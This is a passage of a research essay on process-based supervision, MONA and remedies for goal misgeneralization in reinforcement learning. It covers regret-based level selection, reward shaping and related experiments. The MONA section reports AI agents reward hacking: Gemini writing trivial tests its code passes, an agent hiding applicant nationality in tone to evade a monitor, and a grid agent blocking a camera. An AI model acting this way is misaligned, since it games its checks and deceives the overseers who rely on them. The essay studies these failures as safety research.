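Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, asked why anyone maintaining such a system would keep a rule that reduces its performance. He thought economics offered more hope, since a company could reuse a generic vision network in many products and spread the training cost. Another reader replied that maintainers have a reason to care about process, because a system optimized only for outcomes in training may misbehave in new conditions. DeepSeek's decision not to reward reasoning steps in R1 suggests that developers are indeed drawn to rewarding outcomes.

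OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), co-written by CoinRun's creator Karl Cobbe, applies the idea to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The paper argues that rewarding each correct step directly trains the model to reason in a way that people endorse, while rewarding only the answer may reward an unaligned process. It also reports that step supervision improved accuracy in mathematics, so developers there would not have to give up accuracy to adopt it. The alignment benefit was argued for rather than measured, and the argument is most convincing in mathematics, where a reviewer can check whether a step is valid without knowing how the proof will end.

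### Approval without hindsight

Step rewards have a weakness when training adds them up, because the agent then chooses an early step partly for the later rewards it makes available. The agent learns a process that looks good to the reviewer and also scores well at the end. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes leaving later rewards out when training each step.

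Let $r_j$ be the reward at step $j$. At step $i$, ordinary training favours the action that maximizes

$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big],$$

the reward now plus the discounted rewards expected later. MONA drops the sum and maximizes only

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimizes each action only for its own immediate reward and approval, as if γ were 0. Because the overseer considers later steps when giving approval, the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps. The overseer must judge the action without using what happened afterwards.

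MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn an undeserved reward that neither would earn alone. They built three environments where this was possible. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another for the share of its own tests that its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests.

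In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, whom it should accept, the agent wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and swapping nationalities did not affect its performance.

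The pressure to get the loan decision right was enough to make the ordinary agent hide its reasoning in a code, even without a penalty from the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded the information in tone. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

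The third environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and was then rewarded for pushing in both, while a MONA agent pushed in a single block as intended. In the main version, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, so the overseer was close to ideal. When they made the approval noisy, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do well, and longer horizons also made the camera trick more likely.

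In all three environments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards, including those for the first step, so step rewards alone did not stop the cheating. MONA stopped it by preventing later rewards from influencing earlier actions. In a discussion of a post on the work by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the paper's authors described rewarding steps and blocking this influence as semi-independent choices. A designer can reward steps and still let later rewards influence earlier actions.

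The ban on hindsight matters as well. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers kept the training myopic but made the approval depend on results, namely the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon cheated again by signalling nationality through the tone, because this made the frozen copy more likely to decide correctly.

These demonstrations used environments that the team designed to make cheating easy to see, and the language-model tasks were only two steps long. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred closer monitoring.

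### The price of asking first

Byrnes had already analysed the same scheme in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He worked from a description by Holden Karnofsky, who credited the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes asks readers to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before they press "send". Their boss will then judge whether sending the email would have been a good idea. This employee is stranger than a lazy or disloyal one, because they care whether anyone reads the email only insofar as the boss might have thought about it.

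Suppose an AI system with this attitude is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be exactly the right next step, but an auditor could know that only by understanding the design so far. Because the system isn't trying to advance the project, the auditor has to be able to distinguish this proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones that lead nowhere, not just judge it reasonable. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor had done the work herself, unless she repeats much of it for every audit. He doubts that a system trained this way could get anything significant done.

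Farquhar and colleagues have a theorem that seems to point the other way. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward that an expert would expect to collect by taking over afterwards. A perfectly trained MONA agent then picks, in every state $s$, the best next action on the assumption that the expert continues, and one can show that

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ \ge\ V_{\text{expert}}(s),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward from that state onwards. The agent does at least as well as the expert everywhere. The theorem and the aeroplane do not conflict, because they start from different overseers. Byrnes's auditor cannot make the estimate that the theorem assumes, since she hasn't been working on the project. In the discussion of the MONA post, one of the authors gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would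 then approve going back, and the result would be a somewhat inefficient agent that still gets the booking. That seems right for restaurants. Booking a table takes little context, however, and context is what the bolt example is about.

Both sides accept that MONA gives up strategies people can't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players took its Move 37 for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues see giving up such strategies as the point of the method. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward may be faulty, an overseer can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one that happens to score well.

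Vendrov had a different objection to Ought's proposal: he thought it used scarce human attention in the wrong place. If he knew what outcome a system had been optimized for and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program of several thousand hand-written lines. It would probably also be easier to search automatically for inputs that make the learned system fail. People might therefore do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome. This is a good objection to systems with many separately supervised parts, which become harder to understand as the number of parts grows. It has less force against MONA, which keeps a single network and asks people only to judge its actions. The objection also assumes that knowing the outcome and the environment is enough to predict behaviour. Someone who knew that CoinRun rewarded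 only collecting the coin would have expected the agent to pursue it, unless they had also noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level.

An agent can game approval too. According to Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to control anything on a causal path from its action to a reward it is training for. For an ordinary agent, those paths run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they end with the current step, but that step includes the approval, so the agent still gains by making a bad action look good. Byrnes expects the explanations that accompany proposals to become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them. He still accepts Karnofsky's answer that overselling the next step is not the sort of habit that leads to an AI catastrophe.

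MONA also doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its user, since flattery earns its reward in one step. Farquhar and colleagues' programming agent sometimes wrote a long list of "if" statements, one for each expected test result. They argue that people can spot such tricks more easily than long plans, and that designers can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. Both claims are plausible for today's agents, but the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how small a safe step would be for a much more capable one.

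### Means and ends

Supporters of step rewards often conflate the claim that these rewards constrain how an agent works with the claim that they determine what goal it pursues. The loan experiment supports the first claim, at least when training is myopic. These arguments all give much less support to the second.

Ought presents its case as a restatement of outer alignment, the problem of rewarding what one actually wants. Ought also says that process-based systems lower the risk of a wrong goal inside the system, but its reason is that small, legible parts leave little room for hidden knowledge. Scoring the steps of one large network doesn't provide this benefit. OpenAI's argument is about a chain of thought that people endorse, but a model could write the same valid proof whether its goal was sound mathematics or a good mark.

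CoinRun gives a cleaner test. An overseer could watch every training level and score each move, without error, by how much it helps the character reach the coin. In these levels the coin is always at the far right, so a jump that brings the character closer to the coin also brings it closer to the right-hand end. The overseer would give the same scores if it cared only about the right-hand end. An agent that had learned to go right would receive full approval at every step, and several hundred scores per episode would provide no more evidence about its goal than one. Myopic training would not help, because it changes which rewards influence an action, and here every reward is consistent with both goals.

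Byrnes argues more generally that approval could even encourage long-term goals. An auditor's verdict depends on what she expects to happen next, so a system that is good at winning approval will have expectations about the future too. These expectations correlate with its reward, and the system may come to prefer some futures to others. Byrnes concedes that training will punish the system whenever it sacrifices approval now for something later. But he points out that under ordinary conditions, wanting the project to turn out well helps the system propose steps that the auditor likes, so training reinforces the long-term desire. This desire conflicts with winning approval only in unfamiliar situations, and a system that plans well could get itself into one before any correction arrives.

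This worry depends on how much unseen thinking the system does within a step. If the system does very little, Byrnes worries less about its goals and doubts more that it would be useful. The worry also depends on his expectation that advanced AI will plan with a learned model and judge its plans with a critic, and he says that people who expect something else may reasonably disagree. Karnofsky suggested to him that approving steps might leave fewer tempting proxies than rewarding outcomes does. Byrnes thinks this is possible, but says it would only show that outcome rewards are worse.

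Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, who invented MONA, do not claim to have solved this problem. They note that goal misgeneralization can give an agent goals that differ from its reward. Such an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Training gives it no incentive to do this but doesn't rule it out.

Approval can still work against some wrong goals. In the camera grid, an agent whose goal is to get both blocks into the hole has to block the camera first, and the overseer can withhold approval for that move. But in CoinRun's training levels, an agent whose goal is to go right never has to make a move that an overseer would disapprove of.

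## The view that varied training situations settle the goal

On this view, a proxy goal survives training as long as pursuing it doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the remedy is to train the agent in a situation where it does. How often the reward arrives makes no difference. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so even an overseer who scores every move cannot tell an agent that fetches coins from one that goes right. If the designer puts the coin halfway along a level, out of the agent's path to the right, a single reward at the end is enough to tell them apart, because the agent that fetches the coin earns 10 and the one that runs past it earns nothing.

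The same goes for the assistant that learned Alice's taste in flights from two bookings. Suppose she books again, choosing between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 7 and a night one that costs 8. Under her true weights the flights score −7 and −11, so she takes the daytime flight. Under the wrong weights they score 7 and 10, which would put the night flight first, so those weights no longer fit her bookings.

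Varying the training situations adds no bonus that an agent could collect instead of finishing the task, and nobody has to judge individual steps. But one counterexample doesn't rule out a wrong goal, because the learning algorithm adjusts the network only slightly after each batch of episodes. The result depends on how many counterexamples the agent meets and how much reward it would lose in each by pursuing the wrong goal.

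### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They measured failures of skill by how often each agent died or got stuck, and failures of goal by how often it missed a randomly placed coin and carried on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced failures of goal, and larger shares reduced them further.

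Two percent of 100,000 training levels is only about 2,000, and the reward at stake was also small. Armstrong and colleagues report that a standard agent takes 59% of randomly placed coins anyway, so an agent that only went right would have missed roughly 0.8% of the available reward.

A second experiment was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect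 guide to the cheese.

Variety helped much less in the mazes than in CoinRun, even though most mazes with a larger region, far more than 2%, had the cheese away from the exact corner. A likely reason is that the mistake reduced the mouse's reward only slightly. If the mouse runs to the corner and looks for the cheese from there, it takes a few extra steps, and at a discount factor of 0.999 a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can lose the whole reward.

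### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give both quantities, the share of such levels and the reward at stake in them, an exact form in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return of policy π in level θ under the true reward $R$. The policy's *regret* in that level is its shortfall from the best that any policy ρ could do there:

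$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\rho}V^R(\rho;\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that earns 0.2 in a maze where the best possible return is 0.9 has a regret of 0.7.

Let $R'$ be a proxy reward. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that does best under $R'$ also has zero regret under $R$. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that does best under $R'$ has regret above $C$ under $R$. The definition requires only one such policy because several policies may do equally well under the proxy. For example, if two routes to the right-hand end are equally fast and the coin lies on one of them, an agent that goes right may or may not pick it up.

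Suppose that a share α of the training levels and a share β of the levels in later use are C-distinguishing, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it end with any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible.

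By the paper's first theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy as well as possible in later use but falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$. The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than $C$ of the true return. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the entire return, in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the slack ε. If one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, $C$ is 0.9 and every later level is distinguishing, the policy loses on average at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards.

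This shows that such a policy is possible, but training may not find it. The theorem does not account for inductive bias, which may favour the intended goal or the proxy. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels may have been enough partly because of such a bias.

By the same arithmetic, a proxy policy that loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level loses more than $\alpha C$ on average, so it is ruled out once $\alpha C$ reaches the slack ε. This would explain why the coin and cheese results differ. Random coins made α small and $C$ large, whereas a slightly enlarged cheese region made α large and $C$ tiny.

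*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma that training may lead to goal misgeneralization when the environment is ambiguous between goals, a condition the paper calls "goal-environment ambiguity". The paper is mainly about a different problem, but the lemma holds more generally.

### Choosing levels by regret

Rare levels have little influence on an average over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose to judge a policy by the mix that is worst for it. A second program, the adversary, picks a distribution Λ over levels that makes the policy's regret as large as possible. Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

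$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is *minimax expected regret*. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks those mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese.

Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of the best possible true return in later use. They assume that a policy can observe which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level and have zero regret against any mix, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε against every mix, including the one in later use. This bound no longer depends on the share α. The designer also does not have to guess the proxy, because regret depends only on the true reward.

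The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose. If the generator always puts the coin at the far right, even a perfect adversary cannot choose a level where going right fails. The guarantee also weakens if the adversary is imperfect or the policy sees only part of the level.

The adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing reward, which matters because some randomly generated mazes have no path to the cheese, and every policy scores zero in them. An adversary that minimizes reward will pick these mazes, although agents can't learn anything from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the cheese mazes, and in most runs about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store were unsolvable, compared with around 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measures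 regret correctly gains nothing by choosing it.

### Three grid worlds

The team tested the idea in three worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze with random walls.

| World | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
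| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million with keys and chests. When tested on distinguishing levels, agents that had trained on too few of them scored badly, though they still did well on ordinary levels. These agents also scored highly under the proxy, so they had misgeneralized the goal and not just lost their skills.

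In ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents in two worlds pursued the proxy unless at least about one level in ten was distinguishing. In the third world, one in a hundred was enough to prevent this, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general rule. Even within one world, the necessary share depended on how the agent's input encoded the maze. To favour the wrong goal, the researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once. With the dish encoded once, ordinary training did fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare, and each additional copy made it more likely to fail.

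Longer training helped a little. When the cheese was off the dish in one level in 1,000, the agent from ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the slack ε. But when such levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training reduced misgeneralization less than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

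The simpler of the two regret-based methods, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. A mouse that runs to the corner fails in a rare maze with the cheese in the middle, so that maze enters the store and comes up repeatedly until the mouse learns to solve it.

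The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training, for example by adding or removing a wall, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so editing could produce more distinguishing levels only from those ACCEL had already found.

Both methods require the best possible return in a level. The researchers obtained it in two ways. They calculated it exactly, which was possible only because the mazes are simple. They also estimated it using the highest return that any attempt at the level had earned during training, which requires no knowledge of the game.

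When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. The task became harder for every method as distinguishing levels became rarer, because an adversary cannot replay a level it has never drawn. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

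An agent that does well on average can still fail in particular situations. The team tested one agent from each kind of training in the same maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. The agents trained with the more advanced methods succeeded for more of these positions, but some still failed for certain ones. The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to run, because estimating regret requires extra episodes.

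### When the estimate of regret goes wrong

ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in one case, when it used estimated regret in Keys and Chests. Suppose a distinguishing level has three chests that the agent could open for a return of nearly 3. If the agent has never opened more than one chest there, the estimate treats 1 as the best possible return. When the agent opens one chest, its estimated regret is therefore 0, although its true regret is almost 2. The adversary then discards the level as if the agent had mastered it.

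Regret estimates are more likely to be too low in distinguishing levels, where three chests are scattered through the maze, than in ordinary levels with ten, because an agent rarely finds all three by chance. The distinguishing levels are also the ones it most needs to practise. ACCEL's edits seem to have worsened the problem by filling the store with variants of the levels that the faulty estimates favoured. ACCEL did well in the same world when it used exact regret.

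Reward frequency still matters to this view in one respect. A designer who estimates regret from the agent's own attempts needs some of them to succeed, and few may succeed when reward is sparse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, or using the critic's predictions, but they test neither idea in their experiments.

### Goals left over from earlier training

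Abdel Sadek and colleagues could mix distinguishing levels into training from the start, but a designer who discovers a proxy goal late would have to add them afterwards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates how earlier training affects later goals, though not with this remedy in mind. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal each. Another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more.

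The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in this training had required a choice between objects. Even so, the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$, such that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

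Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest.

After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to the first goal's colour and shape, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' attraction to that feature, and they learned the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent that had learned to reach red crosses and then trained on black crosses would come to value black much less than if the second goal had shared nothing with the first. The order of the stages could therefore change which objects an agent finally preferred.

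This suggests adding levels early in training that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, before the proxy can suppress learning of the intended goal. These runs do not show that a goal survives training that penalizes pursuing it. Each training maze contained only the current goal object, so the second stage never penalized an agent for being drawn to the first goal. The new situations differed from the old ones but did not distinguish the old goal from the new one.

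Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents the agent with a few numbers, such as how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. They report that the model predicts well even for kinds of training sequences it was not fitted to. If this worked outside small mazes, a designer could use such a model to decide which proxies to test for.

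### Two assumptions

The minimax approach depends on two assumptions, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that designers can train an agent in distinguishing levels once they or the adversary have identified them. That is easy when a program generates the levels, and the team hopes that simulators and learned models of the world will make it possible elsewhere. It is harder for the plans that worry Byrnes, such as an agent copying itself to another computer, because a designer would have to build a situation in which the agent could safely try this.

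The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Designers usually check a reward on common situations, and these levels are uncommon by definition. Randomizing the coin's position helped in CoinRun because the game still gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin wherever it was. If the designers had instead rewarded reaching the right-hand end, moving the coin would have taught the agent nothing about coins.

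Varying the training situations is a remedy for goal misgeneralization, but it can aggravate specification gaming. A regret-maximizing adversary could make a faulty reward more harmful. In the boat race, circling the lagoon earned more points than completing the course. Measured by those points, a boat that finished the race properly would have high regret, so the adversary would keep sending it back to that course until it learned to circle.

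### Keeping more than one candidate goal

Armstrong and colleagues try to avoid the second assumption. Their agent trains on ordinary CoinRun levels, then sees levels with randomly placed coins, where it gets no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, uses these unlabelled levels to produce different reward functions that all fit the original training. Related methods for classifying images train several models, or one model with several outputs, and penalize them for relying on the same features.

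The agent explored 50 of the new levels for 50 time steps each, mostly moving right. From the recordings, ACE produced two hypotheses, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The agent could then show a person two pictures, one scoring highly under each hypothesis, and ask which was correct. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps with its own version of the coin reward.

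| Agent | Randomly placed coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent, measuring each agent by how far it outperforms random movement. Their agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But in one recording, it goes back for the coin in the same level where the standard agent gets stuck jumping against the wall.

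The paper presents its method as needing no new reward information in the new levels, but the best agent did get some, because the person's choice supplied the one bit that the training reward lacked. The "prudent" agent, which maximized the average, did not use that bit. In CoinRun an agent can achieve both goals, but only if it goes to the right-hand end first and then comes back for the coin, because taking the coin ends the episode. If the goals conflicted more sharply, maximizing the average could work poorly. Both versions also needed examples of the new situation before they could separate the hypotheses, so they replace only the second assumption. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it only on CoinRun, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work on other tasks.

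### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to find the ambiguity and to judge the agent's behaviour. They trained agents in the cheese maze with cheese regions of different sizes. Two thirds of the way through 75 million training steps, they showed GPT-4 Turbo some of the mouse's paths and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It also listed other possible flaws, which the researchers set aside, so a person still had to choose which suggestions to follow.

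They then put the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 paths. GPT-4 compared these paths in 1,800 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders because it slightly favoured whichever path came second. The researchers trained a reward function on its preferences and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it solved only 10% of mazes itself.

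The new reward improved the mouse's performance in mazes with random cheese for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4 and no difference at size 1. The learned reward reflected GPT-4's judgements on varied mazes and penalized a mouse that ran to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in the original mazes at size 1 the cheese was always in the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that in this case the agent will confuse the cheese with its location unless the designer changes the training mazes or the network. Their attempt to correct the goal through the reward therefore had the same limit as an overseer who scores every move in CoinRun.

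### Asking an expert

If a designer cannot produce any distinguishing levels, the agent might still recognize an unfamiliar situation after training and ask for help. This can work in theory. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreversible mistakes. In general, any algorithm must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the paper's algorithm does nearly as well as the mentor in the long run and asks less and less often.

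An agent that can ask for help may not recognize when to ask. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels ask an expert for help on levels where the coin was somewhere new. Asking consistently improved performance across several rules for deciding when to ask, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state prompted it to ask only after it had made a mistake. The results suggest that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a level with the coin in the middle would look much like any other to the agent, and it would have no reason to ask for help before running past the coin.

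## When an extra reward rules out a wrong goal

Scoring every move in CoinRun's training levels does not distinguish the goal of fetching coins from the goal of going right, but a better-designed extra reward might, even if the coin stays in the same place. A much smaller game is enough to test this, because every return in it is easy to calculate by hand.

### Two ways for a goal to stay hidden

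A goal is *consistent with training* if the agent's behaviour in the training levels is the best way to achieve that goal there. After ordinary CoinRun training, the consistent goals include fetching the coin, going right and reaching the wall. An extra reward rules out one of these goals if an agent pursuing that goal would no longer get the highest return in training.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such sets for a neighbouring problem, in which an observer watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function. Suppose the observer sees a policy π that is optimal in an environment $E$. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the total reward, under a candidate reward $R$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. The rewards that fit the observation are

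$$K(E,\pi)=\{R:\ Q_R(s,\pi(s))\ge Q_R(s,a)\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a\}.$$

Under these rewards, the agent could not have gained by departing from π at any point. If the observer watches the agent in several environments, each environment gives a set of such rewards, and only the rewards in every set remain possible.

No experiment can rule out some of the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. If $R$ fits, so does $R$ multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and consider it superficial, since rescaling a reward never changes what an agent does.

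Unidentifiability is *experimental* when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that the observer has tried. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest route to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell y also has a smaller reward, which the agent picks up when a shortest route passes through it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour until the observer moves the walls. If the agent then chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how much.

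An observer who can build any environment can remove this second kind of ambiguity quickly. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and the observer finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble on the best or worst state, and the observer adjusts the odds until the agent's preference flips. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so about twenty are enough to measure 100 states to within one percent of the range.

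With a single environment, the observer must guess among the consistent rewards. Amin and Singh simulated this on 10-by-10 grids where the true rewards were 10, 1 or 0. Even the best combination of grid and guessing rule they tried produced an error of more than 5 for at least one cell.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this problem. An agent's behavior in CoinRun's training levels doesn't show whether its goal is to fetch the coin or to go right, but a new level can distinguish the two. It is not yet known whether a denser reward in the training levels could do the same.

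### A corridor with a coin

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 5 and can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. The coin is in cell 0 in a fraction α of the levels and in cell 10 in the rest. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

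An agent that fetches the coin earns 1 in every level. An agent that goes right earns 1 when the coin is in cell 10 and nothing when it is in cell 0, because it spends the rest of the episode against the right-hand wall. Its average return is 1 − α, which is α less than that of the agent that fetches the coin.

Now add 0.1 for each step that brings the agent nearer the coin and subtract 0.1 for each step away. The coin is five steps from the start in both kinds of level, so fetching it now earns 1.5. Going right earns 1.5 in ordinary levels and −0.5 in the others, for an average of

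$$1.5(1-\alpha)-0.5\alpha = 1.5-2\alpha.$$

The gap has doubled to 2α, but a coin worth 2 would have had the same effect without any extra rewards. More importantly, the gap is still 0 when α is 0, because both agents take the same five steps to the right and collect the same five bonuses.

If the designer leaves out the penalty for stepping away from the coin, an agent that steps back and forth for 100 steps gets nearer the coin 50 times and earns 5, compared with 1.5 for going straight to it. The best policy is to pace until time has almost run out and then take the coin at step 99, for a return of 6.2. Pacing earns 5 wherever the coin is, so this bonus makes fetching the coin and going right both bad policies and does not help to choose between them.

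Even a constant bonus can change which behavior earns the most reward. If every step earns 0.02, an agent that never takes the coin earns 2, while one that goes straight to it earns 1.1. Amin and Singh could treat a constant as harmless because the environments they consider run forever. Knox points out that adding a constant to every reward is safe when all episodes from a given state last equally long. Episodes vary in length in a game that ends when the agent reaches a goal.

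### Shaping that adds up to nothing

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer assigns each state $s$ a score Φ(s), its *potential*. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving

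$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and every other policy falls short of it by the same margin as before.

Ng and colleagues prove the result state by state. The value of an optimal action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. When they subtract Φ(s) from both sides of this equation and rearrange it, they obtain the same equation for the shaped game. The values of actions in the two games are therefore related by

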